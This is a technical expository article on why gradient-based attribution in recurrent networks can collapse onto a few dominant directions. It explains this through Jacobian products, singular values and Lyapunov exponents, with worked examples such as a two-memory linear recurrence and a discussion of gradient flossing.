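# Gradient attribution through long recurrent computations, and when it collapses onto a few dominant directions

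## What a gradient says about an earlier step

Gradient attribution explains a neural network's output by giving each part of the input a score, which is the derivative of a chosen output with respect to that part. A word or sensor reading scores high if a small change in it would change the output a lot. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs only one backward pass through the network, the same kind that training uses. It may work less well when a network reaches its output through many repeated steps. The derivative then contains a long product of matrices, and long products tend to amplify a few directions far more than the rest. If only those few remain, the explanations of different outputs may look much the same.

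### State, input, update, readout

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, start from the simplest version, which in slightly different letters from theirs is

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + B x_t + b), \qquad o_t = C h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the state. The first equation is the update, which combines the old state with the new input and applies a function $\phi$, such as tanh, to each resulting number. The second equation is the readout, which turns the state into outputs. The matrices are the same at every step. More elaborate recurrent computations have the same form, with a more complicated update.

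Backpropagation through time is the standard way to differentiate such a network. It unrolls the loop into an ordinary network of $T$ layers, one for each step, which all share the same weights. It then applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. The textbook chapter *Backpropagation Through Time* gives the example of a text of a thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). The first input goes through about a thousand matrix products to reach the output, and computing the derivative takes another thousand.

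An explanation starts from a query, the one output quantity that the user wants explained. Suppose it is the score of class $k$ at the last step. That score equals $c^\top h_T$, where $c$ is the $k$-th row of $C$ written as a column. A small change in $h_{t-1}$ reaches $h_t$ through the Jacobian $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$, which for the network above is $\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(a_t))\,W$, with $a_t$ standing for the argument of $\phi$. A small change in $h_0$ therefore reaches $h_T$ through the Jacobian product $P = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$, and the gradient of the query is

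$$\frac{\partial (c^\top h_T)}{\partial h_0} = P^\top c = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_T^\top c .$$

A computer evaluates this from right to left, one matrix times one vector per step, and never builds $P$ itself. To score an input $x_t$ instead of the starting state, one stops the backward pass at $h_t$ and multiplies once more, by the derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$:

$$\frac{\partial (c^\top h_T)}{\partial x_t} = B^\top \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(a_t))\, J_{t+1}^\top \cdots J_T^\top c .$$

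The query appears only once in these formulas, at the far right. The Jacobians depend on the inputs and on the states the network passed through, but not on $c$. Asking about a different class changes the starting vector but not the matrices that multiply it, so the product loses the same information for every query.

The result is a vector for each step, and the common attribution methods differ in how they turn it into scores. Saliency takes the absolute values of the derivatives, or the length of the vector. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value. In a linear network that starts from a zero state and has no constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input (often all zeros) to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the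 two inputs. The resulting scores add up to the difference in output. In a recurrent network, each point on that line produces its own sequence of states and therefore its own Jacobian product, so integrated gradients averages over many products while the other two methods use one.

### What a long product keeps

Any matrix stretches some directions more than others. The singular value decomposition makes this exact by writing

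$$P = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 ,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one on the input side, the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one on the output side, and $P$ sends each $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Putting this into the gradient gives

$$P^\top c = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top c)\, v_i .$$

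So the gradient is a weighted sum of the directions $v_i$, where the weight on $v_i$ is the query's overlap $u_i^\top c$ multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is a thousand times $\sigma_2$, a query needs a thousand times as much overlap with $u_2$ as with $u_1$ for the two directions to contribute equally. Under conditions derived in the next section, the first term is much larger than all the others for nearly every query, so the gradient is close to $v_1$ up to sign and size.

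Two numbers summarize how unequal a matrix's singular values are. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, cites a rule of thumb that solving an equation with a matrix whose condition number is $10^p$ loses at least $p$ digits of precision. Effective rank is the number of directions with non-negligible singular values, and it has no single agreed definition. One version counts the singular values that lie within a chosen factor of the largest. Engelken does something close to this by fixing an acceptable condition number and finding how many directions can be included without exceeding it. A smoother version divides the singular values by their sum, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. Two equal singular values then give an effective rank of 2, while the values 1000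 and 1 give about 1.008.

Since the singular values of a long product tend to grow or shrink exponentially with its length, it makes sense to take their logarithm and divide by the number of steps:

$$\lambda_i^{(T)} = \frac{1}{T}\log \sigma_i(J_T \cdots J_1), \qquad \lambda_i = \lim_{T \to \infty} \lambda_i^{(T)} .$$

The left-hand quantity is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, and the right-hand one is the Lyapunov exponent itself. An exponent of $-0.1$ means that a small change along the corresponding direction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over a hundred steps. Engelken explains that a theorem by Oseledets guarantees that the limit exists for almost every starting state, and that in ergodic systems (those whose long-run averages are the same wherever they start) the exponents do not depend on the starting state. Vogt and colleagues point out that the theory also covers networks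 driven by inputs, provided the input source's statistics stay constant over time.

The exponents separate two things that are easy to confuse. The size of the gradient depends on the exponents themselves, whereas the lopsidedness of the product depends on the differences between them, because

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_m} \approx \exp\big((\lambda_1 - \lambda_m)\,T\big).$$

All the exponents can be negative, so that every gradient vanishes, while the ratio between them still explodes. The largest exponent can also be zero, so that the gradient keeps a reasonable size while its components outside one direction shrink. Engelken tested the estimate on tanh networks of 80 units, using 256-bit arithmetic, and found that the measured condition number grew exponentially with the number of steps and agreed well with the estimate.

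Engelken notes that the link between exponents and backpropagated gradients is rigorous only in the infinite-time limit, and that recurrent networks often compute during transients, before their dynamics settle into long-run behaviour. Attribution always concerns a finite span and one particular input, so it depends on the finite-time spectrum of that run. The infinite-time exponents are best read as a forecast of that spectrum.

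### Computing the exponents without the product

Multiplying the Jacobians together and decomposing the product, as the definition suggests, quickly fails in practice. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits. If the largest and smallest exponents differ by 0.5 per step, the condition number passes $10^{16}$ after about 74 steps, and rounding error then swamps the smallest singular values. Decomposing each Jacobian separately and multiplying the singular values also fails because, as *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) explains, the output directions of one Jacobian need not line up with the input directions of the next.

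The standard remedy uses the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a factor $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length one and an upper-triangular factor $R$. One starts with a set of perpendicular unit vectors $Q_0$, pushes them through one Jacobian, and splits the result:

$$J_t Q_{t-1} = Q_t R_t .$$

The diagonal entries of $R_t$ record how much each direction stretched once the components along the earlier directions are out of the way. One stores their logarithms, throws the rest of $R_t$ away, and carries the fresh perpendicular vectors $Q_t$ into the next step. After $T$ steps, $P Q_0 = Q_T R_T \cdots R_1$. The diagonal of a product of triangular matrices is just the product of their diagonals, so the average stored logarithm

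$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log (R_t)_{ii}$$

estimates the $i$-th exponent, and no badly conditioned matrix ever appears.

The splitting need not happen at every step. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) does it only often enough to keep the vectors well separated. Vogt and colleagues ran the procedure over 100 steps on 10 input sequences and averaged the results. This took about 4% of the time they needed to train the same networks. The state must include everything the network carries forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a memory cell next to each ordinary unit, so Engelken requires a Jacobian twice the usual width.

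At finite $T$, the QR averages depend somewhat on the starting vectors and only approximate the logarithms of the true singular values. Researchers also often discard an initial warm-up period to keep transients out of the estimate, as in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). This is sensible for studying long-run dynamics, but an attribution back to the first input must include those transients.

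### A problem from training

Researchers first encountered these products as an obstacle to learning. Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, described the difficulty in terms that also fit attribution. In a randomly chosen network, an input from the distant past usually has very little influence on the present state, so in practice backpropagation fails to detect that this input is partly responsible for the desired output. Hochreiter traced this to a product of weights and slopes that shrinks or grows exponentially.

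Hochreiter's later English account, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, quantifies this shrinkage. The logistic function, a common choice for $\phi$ at the time, has a slope of at most 1/4, so every factor along a path from unit to unit is below one as long as the weights stay below 4. Larger weights don't prevent the shrinkage, because they push units into the flat parts of the function, where the slope is close to zero. On a task where the first symbol of a sequence determines the last, one gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials across a gap of 4 steps and in none across a gap of 10. An LSTM, built so that error flows through special units at constant size, succeeded in every trial across a gap of 100.

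Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argued that no choice of weights lets a recurrent network both store information robustly and learn efficiently by gradient descent. To hold a bit of information against noise, a network has to keep its state near an attractor, a set of states towards which the dynamics pull it back. This pull shrinks small differences between states, so the derivative of the present state with respect to an early one decays exponentially with the number of steps between them.

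El Hihi and Bengio's *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* contains a companion result that has had less attention but is closer to the subject here. It compares recurrent networks with Markov models, in which a matrix of transition probabilities takes the place of the Jacobian. Such a matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1, so the product of these matrices cannot vanish, but it converges to a matrix of lower rank. In the extreme case where only that eigenvalue remains, every early state gets the same score for any given later event. The equal scores are correct, because the chain's later state no longer depends on where it started.

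*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives general conditions for gradients to vanish or explode. If the slope of $\phi$ never exceeds $\gamma$ (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the logistic function), gradients must vanish when the largest singular value of $W$ is below $1/\gamma$. The paper states this condition for the largest eigenvalue, but its proof uses the norm of $W$, which is the largest singular value. The two can differ greatly. For example, both eigenvalues of $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ are 0.5, but the matrix stretches the vector $(0, 1)^\top$ about tenfold.

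Their supplement also shows that, in a linear network whose recurrent matrix has eigenvalues of distinct sizes, the backpropagated vector lines up with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue among those along which the vector has a component. Pascanu and colleagues dealt with exploding gradients by clipping, which shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold but leaves its direction unchanged. Engelken's more recent remedy addresses both length and direction by training several Lyapunov exponents towards zero. Tasks with longer delays needed more exponents near zero, which suggests that the number of surviving directions matters for learning too, though Engelken cautions that in these tasks a longer delay also means more values to store.

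### The claim and four questions

The claim examined here is that when many recurrent steps separate an input from an output, gradient attribution returns nearly the same pattern for every query and therefore misleads. The history above makes the similarity plausible but does not establish that it misleads. Results about training do not carry over unchanged, because a training gradient sums contributions from every step at which a shared weight acts, so much larger short-range terms can hide a small long-range one. Attribution computes a separate gradient for each step. Multiplying all the scores within one early step by the same positive number therefore leaves the ranking of its features intact, unless rounding error interferes, but a comparison between an early step and a late one depends on their relative scale.

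1. Is the gradient too small or too large? The length of the backpropagated vector, plotted against the number of steps, answers this. A tiny gradient is no proof of error, since the network may have discarded the input.

2. Does its direction ignore the query? One can backpropagate several different queries, scale each result to length one and compare the angles between them. The angles between the query vectors before the backward pass serve as a control, because queries that start out nearly parallel will end up nearly parallel without any help from a long product.

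3. Does it disagree with interventions? Here one changes or removes an input, runs the network again and compares the effect with the score. A derivative concerns infinitesimal changes, and a replaced word is a large one. Agreement and collapse can also go together: if a network has kept only one direction of its early state, every output depends on that direction alone, and identical attributions are the right answer.

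4. Is the path cut? Some computations contain a step with no useful derivative, such as choosing a single word from a list of probabilities. In others the programmer detaches the state after a fixed number of steps to save memory, a practice that *Backpropagation Through Time* describes as one way to truncate the gradient. If no other path connects the early step to the output, its score is then exactly zero, whatever the singular values are and however strongly the early step affects the output.

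## A linear recurrence with two memories

A network that holds only two numbers, and updates them without any nonlinearity, is small enough to answer these questions by hand. Call the numbers the slow memory and the fast memory, after how quickly they fade. At each step the slow memory keeps 0.99 of its content, the fast memory keeps 0.90, and new input adds to both:

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

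The Jacobian is the same diagonal matrix at every step, so the Jacobian product over $T$ steps has $0.99^T$ and $0.90^T$ on its diagonal, and these gains are also its singular values. The leading singular direction is the slow memory, whose gain is exactly $1.1^T$ times that of the other memory.

The query $c = (1, 100)^\top$ gives an output that weights the fast memory 100 times as heavily as the slow one. The gradient of this output with respect to the starting state is $(0.99^T,\ 100 \cdot 0.90^T)$.

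| Steps | Slow gain | Fast gain | Ratio of gains | Gradient of the query | Angle to the slow axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 2.6 | (0.904, 34.9) | 88.5° |
| 48 | 0.617 | 0.00636 | 97 | (0.617, 0.636) | 45.9° |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0000266 | 13,781 | (0.366, 0.00266) | 0.42° |

The gradient lies almost entirely along the fast memory after 10 steps, as the weights would suggest, but almost entirely along the slow memory after 100. By then the slow memory's gain is 13,781 times the fast memory's, which outweighs the fast memory's 100-fold larger weight. The two components are equal when the ratio of gains reaches 100, after $\log 100 / \log 1.1 \approx 48$ steps.

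A query that reads only the fast memory, $c = (0, 1)^\top$, is an exception. Its gradient after 100 steps is $(0,\ 0.0000266)$, and it points along the fast memory however long the run. But if the query gives the slow memory a weight of just 0.001, the gradient becomes $(0.000366,\ 0.0000266)$, and the slow component is about 14 times the fast one.

The queries $(1, 1)^\top$ and $(1, -1)^\top$ start out perpendicular. The angle between their gradients is 42° after 10 steps and 0.008° after 100, so by then the two explanations are practically identical. Gradients can collapse onto one direction long before they vanish. Here the slow gain is still 0.366 after 100 steps and would take about 687 steps to fall to 0.001.

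Even at 100 steps, the gradients for the two queries still differ slightly. Subtracting one from the other leaves $(0,\ 0.0000531)$, which is the correct gradient for the difference between the two outputs. The subtraction works as long as the computer keeps enough digits. If each unit of the network holds a mixture of the two memories, each score is the sum of a large slow part and a tiny fast part. Double precision loses the fast part once the slow part is more than $10^{16}$ times larger, which happens after about 387 steps. Single precision, with about 7 digits, loses it after about 170.

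### The rank-one formula

None of this requires diagonal matrices. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the other singular values of a Jacobian product, then $P \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and so

$$P^\top c \approx \sigma_1 (u_1^\top c)\, v_1 .$$

The query affects the gradient only through the scalar $u_1^\top c$. It can change the gradient's sign and length, but the gradient always lies along $v_1$.

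How good the approximation is depends on the query as well as the matrix. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $c$ and the line through $u_1$, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between the gradient and the line through $v_1$. The part of the gradient along $v_1$ has length $\sigma_1 |c| \cos\theta$, while everything perpendicular to it has length at most $\sigma_2 |c| \sin\theta$. Dividing one by the other gives

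$$\tan \alpha \le \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} \tan\theta .$$

With only two memories this is an equality. The query $(1, 100)^\top$ has $\tan\theta = 100$, so after 100 steps $\tan\alpha = 100/13{,}781$, which gives the 0.42° in the table. In a larger network, a random query is usually nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With 1,000 units its $\tan\theta$ is typically a few tens, and a singular-value ratio of a few thousand is enough to bring its gradient within about a degree of $v_1$.

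Čukarska, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Random-Feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems*, use the same decomposition to bound the gradient's length. Their setting is the neural ODE, a network whose state follows a differential equation instead of moving in discrete steps. They split the vector that starts the backward pass into its overlap with $u_1$ and a perpendicular remainder. In the notation used here, the result is

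$$\sigma_1\, |u_1^\top c| \;\le\; |P^\top c| \;\le\; \sigma_1\, |c| .$$

For the query $(1, 100)^\top$ after 100 steps, the bounds are 0.366 and 36.6. The true length is 0.366, so the lower bound is almost exact. A query exactly on the fast memory has zero overlap, so its lower bound is zero, which every length satisfies.

Čukarska and colleagues also derive a lower bound for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. That step looks weaker because it relies on an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the state. The effect could still be small, or contributions from different times could cancel. Attribution to an earlier state requires only the bounds above.

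### Oseledets' theorem and the backward pass

Every Jacobian in the two-memory network is the same, whereas the Jacobians in a trained recurrent network change with the inputs and states. The example is still relevant because of Oseledets' theorem, also called the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which describes directions as well as exponents.

*Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem* (Filip, 2017) introduces the theorem with a single matrix that has positive eigenvalues. Under repeated multiplication by this matrix, a typical vector eventually grows at the rate of the largest eigenvalue. Only vectors in the span of the other eigenvectors grow more slowly. The theorem extends this result to changing matrices, such as two fixed matrices multiplied in an order decided by coin flips. It plays the role for matrix products that the law of large numbers plays for sums.

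The version in an appendix to *Combining losing games into a winning game* (2015) suits recurrent networks well. Let $J_1, J_2, \dots$ be a random sequence of $d \times d$ matrices that is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic, and suppose that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max(0, \log \|J_1\|) < \infty .$$

Then, with probability 1, the following hold for $P_T = J_T \cdots J_1$:

- The matrices $(P_T^\top P_T)^{1/(2T)}$ converge to a limit whose eigenvalues are $e^{\lambda_1} \ge \dots \ge e^{\lambda_d}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are constants, the Lyapunov exponents.
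- The growth rate $\frac{1}{T}\log |P_T v|$ of any nonzero vector $v$ converges to one of these exponents. It converges to $\lambda_1$ unless $v$ lies in a particular smaller subspace, and the vectors with slower and slower rates form a nested series of subspaces.

The condition on the expectation stops rare, enormous matrices from dominating the product. A tanh network always meets it, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so no Jacobian can stretch a vector more than $W$ does. An exponent may equal $-\infty$, which covers networks that erase some directions completely.

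The eigenvectors of $P_T^\top P_T$ are the input directions $v_i$. If $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$, then $v_1$ converges as the end of the span moves further away, so for long spans it depends little on exactly where the span ends. *Continuity of the Oseledets Decomposition* (2015) bases a proof on this link, obtaining the theorem's nested subspaces as limits of subspaces spanned by singular vectors of finite products.

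The ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ takes about $\log R / (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$ steps to reach $R$, where $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ is the Lyapunov gap. The two memories have exponents of $-0.0101$ and $-0.1054$, and their gap of 0.0953 gives the 48 steps found above. With a gap of 0.01, reaching the same ratio would take about 460 steps. For any actual network this is only an estimate, because the theorem puts no limit on how slowly a product approaches its long-run behaviour.

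Kuptsov and Parlitz (2011), in *Theory and computation of covariant Lyapunov vectors*, call the limits of the $v_i$ forward Lyapunov vectors. Almost every vector multiplied by the transposed Jacobians, from late steps to early ones, ends up in the subspace spanned by the forward Lyapunov vectors with the largest exponent. If only one direction has that exponent, all generic queries line up with it, but if several directions share it, the queries can still differ within the subspace those directions span. Adding another memory with a gain of 0.99 to the example would allow two distinguishable patterns instead of one.

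Kuptsov and Parlitz recommend computing forward Lyapunov vectors by running the QR procedure backward in time with the transposed Jacobians. The leading vector only needs rescaling, so computing it amounts to ordinary backpropagation. The algorithm works because the starting vector does not matter, and in attribution that vector is the query.

### Large gaps that cancel, and zero gaps that do not help

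It would be convenient if one could predict collapse by looking at individual Jacobians, or at least at the exponents. Neither is fully reliable.

If every Jacobian is a rotation, their product is also a rotation and all its singular values are 1, so gradients never collapse onto a few directions. The backward pass rotates all queries by the same amount, so perpendicular queries still have perpendicular gradients after a million steps. In a nonlinear network, choosing a rotation for the recurrent matrix $W$ does not guarantee this, because unequal slopes of $\phi$ scale some directions more than others.

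Strongly lopsided Jacobians can also cancel. Suppose a step multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, then a quarter turn exchanges the coordinates, and then the same lopsided step occurs again:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

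Each lopsided step has a singular-value ratio of 100, but their product is a quarter turn with both singular values equal to 1. Its ratio is therefore 1, not the 10,000 that multiplying the two ratios would give, because the direction that gained a factor of 10 in one step lost it in the other. Collapse therefore depends on whether successive steps favour the same content. Some relevance rules produce matrices whose entries are all positive, and these cannot undo each other's alignment in this way.

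A random version of this example shows that the exponents can be very sensitive to small changes in probability. Amorim, Durães and Melo (2025), in *Analyticity of the Lyapunov exponents of random products of matrices*, attribute it to Kifer. Each step applies either $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ or a quarter turn, chosen at random. The largest exponent is $\log 2$ if turns never occur, but 0 if they occur with any positive probability, because each turn switches which coordinate doubles and which halves, and the doubling and halving balance out over an infinite run.

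Over a finite span, the product can collapse even though both exponents are zero. If each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a turn, about 91% of 100-step runs contain no turn, and their product is $\mathrm{diag}(2^{100}, 2^{-100})$, which is very nearly rank one. Collapse is also common when turns are frequent. If half of all steps are turns, the doublings and halvings over 100 steps leave a net power of 2 that varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 10. The ratio of singular values is 4 raised to the absolute value of that power, so ratios in the thousands are common. In roughly one run in eight, the ratio is 4 or less and the queries remain easy to tell apart.

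The sudden jump in the exponent is unusual. Amorim and colleagues prove that the largest exponent varies smoothly with the probabilities if it exceeds the next one and the random choice already draws from the whole set of matrices. Kifer's example fails the second condition because turns start with probability zero.

Products can also align without any randomness or any gap. Consider an object that moves at constant speed, with its position and velocity as the state. Over $T$ steps,

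$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & T \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^\top c = \begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ T c_1 + c_2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both Lyapunov exponents are zero, yet the gradient turns towards the starting velocity for every query, because a small error in speed adds up over time. After 100 steps, the gradients for the queries $(1, 1)^\top$ and $(1, -1)^\top$ are 0.011° apart, nearly as close as in the two-memory network. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) describes this behaviour for matrices of the same kind, called shears, under which vectors align as a power of time rather than exponentially. So although a positive gap normally leads to eventual collapse, collapse can also happen when the gap is zero.

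### A property of the function

It is tempting to blame backpropagation for all this, as though information about the query leaked away during the backward pass. But the Jacobian product is the derivative of the map from the early state to the late one, and one can obtain it without going backward at all. One nudges each coordinate of the early state in turn and follows the small change forward. For any small change $\delta$ and any query $c$,

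$$c^\top (P\delta) = (P^\top c)^\top \delta .$$

The left-hand side follows the change forward and then reads off the output, while the right-hand side computes the gradient first and then applies it to the change. The two calculations must give the same number, so if every gradient lies along $v_1$, small changes perpendicular to $v_1$ leave all those outputs almost unchanged. *Adjoint shadowing directions in hyperbolic systems for sensitivity analysis* (Ni, 2018) proves the corresponding identity for differential equations.

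A near-rank-one product is therefore a property of the function the network computes, and the gradient correctly describes how that function responds to small changes. In the two-memory network, it is correct for changes of any size. Adding 1 to the slow memory at the start raises the output of the query $(1, 100)^\top$ by 0.366 after 100 steps, and adding 1 to the fast memory raises it by 0.00266. These increases exactly equal the attribution scores, so the attribution is perfectly faithful even though it has collapsed. A method that attributed this query's output mainly to the fast memory would be wrong about the effect of equal changes to the two memories, even if it looked more informative.

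Gradient scores can misrank the two memories when finite changes behave differently from small ones. In a modified version of the recurrence, the fast memory keeps 0.90 of its content at each step while that content is below 1, but keeps all of it from 1 upwards. It starts at 0.5, and the output weights both memories equally. The gradient after 100 steps is the same as before, 0.366 for the slow memory and 0.0000266 for the fast one. But raising the fast memory by 1 makes it start at 1.5 and stay there, which raises the output by about 1.5. Raising the slow memory by 1 still adds only 0.366. The fast memory therefore has about 4 times the effect of the slow one under this intervention, even though its gradient is more than 13,000 times smaller. The derivative is correct at the starting point but does not apply on the other side of the threshold.

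Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, have the opposite problem. Ni studies long-time averages and assumes that the system settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts, so the infinite-time average does not depend on the starting state. But the derivative of a long finite average with respect to that state typically grows exponentially with the averaging time. This happens because a small change keeps growing in the linear approximation, whereas a real difference between two trajectories stops growing once it is as large as the system's normal fluctuations. Derivatives with respect to a parameter have the same problem, which Ni points out makes methods that carry derivatives forward fail as well as those that carry them backward. The proposed remedy is to compare the original trajectory with one that has a slightly different parameter and a different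 start, chosen so that the two stay close together.

A reader can also misread an accurate gradient by taking a small score to mean no influence. A score measures the effect per unit of change. If the fast memory starts with a content of 100,000 and the slow one with a content of 1, then after 100 steps they contribute 2.66 and 0.366 to an output that weights them equally, even though the fast memory has a much smaller score. Gradient times input would give these contributions correctly here because the network is linear.

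Units matter for the same reason. Measuring the fast memory in units 1,000 times larger multiplies its weight in any query by 1,000 and delays the changeover by about 72 steps, although the network still computes the same thing. Kuptsov and Parlitz note that, in general, singular vectors and forward Lyapunov vectors depend on how length is measured in the state space. The Lyapunov exponents don't depend on this choice, so rescaling can change when collapse begins but not its long-run rate.

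### One pattern for all queries, but not for all steps

In the two-memory network the Jacobian never changes, so $v_1$ is always the slow memory and every early step gets the same pattern. In general, $v_1$ depends on the trajectory and on the span of steps considered. Kuptsov and Parlitz note that the Lyapunov vectors change from point to point along a trajectory even though the exponents stay constant.

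The inputs alone can change which early content matters, and when, if a special input symbol makes the network swap the contents of its two memories. Suppose that symbol arrives after step 30 of a 100-step run. Content that starts in the slow memory then spends 30 steps there and 70 in the fast one, for an overall gain of 0.00046. Content that starts in the fast memory spends 30 steps there and 70 in the slow one, for a gain of 0.021. The leading direction for the starting state is now the fast memory, by a factor of about 45. For any state after the swap, it is the slow memory again. If the symbol arrives after step 70 instead, the leading direction is the slow memory at the start, switches to the fast memory after step 40, and switches back at the swap.

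How strongly a network amplifies small changes also depends on the input. Storm, Linander and Bec (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, study this in feedforward networks, where layers take the place of time steps. The largest finite-time exponent differs between inputs, and some inputs can have large positive values even when the average is zero. The degree of collapse should therefore vary between examples in the same dataset.

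This means an attribution map can vary in detail over time even when its pattern doesn't depend on the query. The scores for each input come from the gradient at that step multiplied by derivatives that also depend on the step, so the pattern may change from word to word and from example to example. But once the gradients of two queries become proportional at some step, they stay proportional by the same factor at every earlier step, because the same Jacobians multiply both. The early part of one query's map is then a copy of the other's, up to a single change of sign and scale. Variation across steps is therefore no evidence against collapse, and testing for collapse requires running a second query on the same input.

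## Randomly connected and chaotic recurrent networks

The two-memory network collapses because the same Jacobian applies at every step and favours the slow memory each time. A network with random weights has no such built-in bias and has many more directions to lose, so it gives a better idea of how fast collapse happens without deliberate design. Engelken measured that speed directly and found a way to slow the collapse.

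### Measuring collapse and slowing it down

The networks have 80 tanh units and Gaussian random weights with variance $g^2/80$, where the gain $g$ sets the connection strength. Engelken set $g$ to 1, the value at which a large network without input goes from silent to chaotic, and drove the networks with a stream of random numbers. To measure collapse over $m$ directions, one applies the Jacobian product to $m$ perpendicular vectors and divides the largest singular value of the resulting matrix by the $m$-th largest.

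The ratio measured in 256-bit arithmetic matched the estimate from the exponents, $\exp((\lambda_1-\lambda_m)T)$, across values of $m$ and over time. The estimate also captured effects of the networks' finite size, which theories of infinitely large networks usually miss.

Engelken's remedy, gradient flossing, adds the squares of the first $k$ exponents to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flossing}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i^2 .$$

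Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until those exponents are close to zero. It differentiates through the QR procedure, so it never handles the badly conditioned product directly. After 500 rounds of flossing on the first 15 exponents, the condition number had fallen by a factor that grew exponentially with the number of steps. This follows from the formula, in which narrowing $\lambda_1-\lambda_m$ by 0.05 per step divides the ratio by 12 after 50 steps and by 148 after 100. More directions also stayed within a condition number of $10^5$. That gives the gradients for different queries more directions in which they can differ, although Engelken did not compare attributions across queries.

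Flossing also helped the networks learn tasks with longer delays. On a task that requires repeating an input after a delay, ordinary networks did not train reliably beyond 20 steps, while flossed networks did at 40. On a harder task, in which the network must report whether two earlier binary inputs differ, accuracy without flossing fell to chance at delays of 40 steps or more. It stayed above 80% at a delay of 70 when Engelken flossed both before and during training. Engelken flossed up to 75 of the 80 exponents in these runs, so the results do not show what flossing 15 would achieve.

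The results also don't show that the collapse onto a few directions was what limited training, because flossing also keeps gradients from vanishing. At a delay of 70, the gradient with respect to the starting state fell below $10^{-6}$ without flossing and stayed small. With flossing, it jumped above $10^{-2}$ after each episode. The gradient with respect to the weights also gained directions, as its 20th and 40th singular values peaked at each episode while the largest hardly changed. But this gradient sums contributions from many time spans, and Engelken interprets the change as flossing balancing long and short spans better.

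On a version of the task with three input streams, the largest exponent of successful flossed networks followed roughly $-0.2\,e^{-0.03d}$ for a delay of $d$ steps, and the same curve fitted the tenth exponent. At a delay of 70 steps, this gives an exponent of about $-0.024$, which shrinks a small change to 18% of its size over the whole delay. Changes along the first and tenth directions shrink by similar amounts, so these networks had not collapsed onto one direction.

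Engelken also tracked how much the gradient overlapped with the direction towards which small changes grow. The overlap rose at about the time accuracy passed chance, with or without flossing, which is a reason not to treat strong overlap as a fault in itself.

### How many directions survive

For random networks there is a formula for the whole spectrum. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* derives it for large networks of $N$ units that update in discrete steps, with no input and a gain just above 1. Successive Jacobians then behave almost like independent random matrices, and

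$$\lambda_i \approx \lambda_1 + \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1-\tfrac{i}{N}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_m} \approx \left(1-\tfrac{m}{N}\right)^{-T/2} .$$

One can use this to estimate how many directions keep at least a thousandth of the largest gain.

| Steps | Share of directions | In a network of 80 units | In a network of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 60 | 749 |
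| 100 | 13% | 10 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 1 | 14 |

A random network loses most of its directions within 100 steps but takes far longer to lose all but one. The top two exponents differ by about $1/(2N)$, so their gains differ by a factor of 1,000 after roughly 1,100 steps with 80 units and 14,000 steps with 1,000 units. During that time, two queries can still produce different gradients, but only within a shrinking set of directions. These figures are rough because the formula describes long-run averages.

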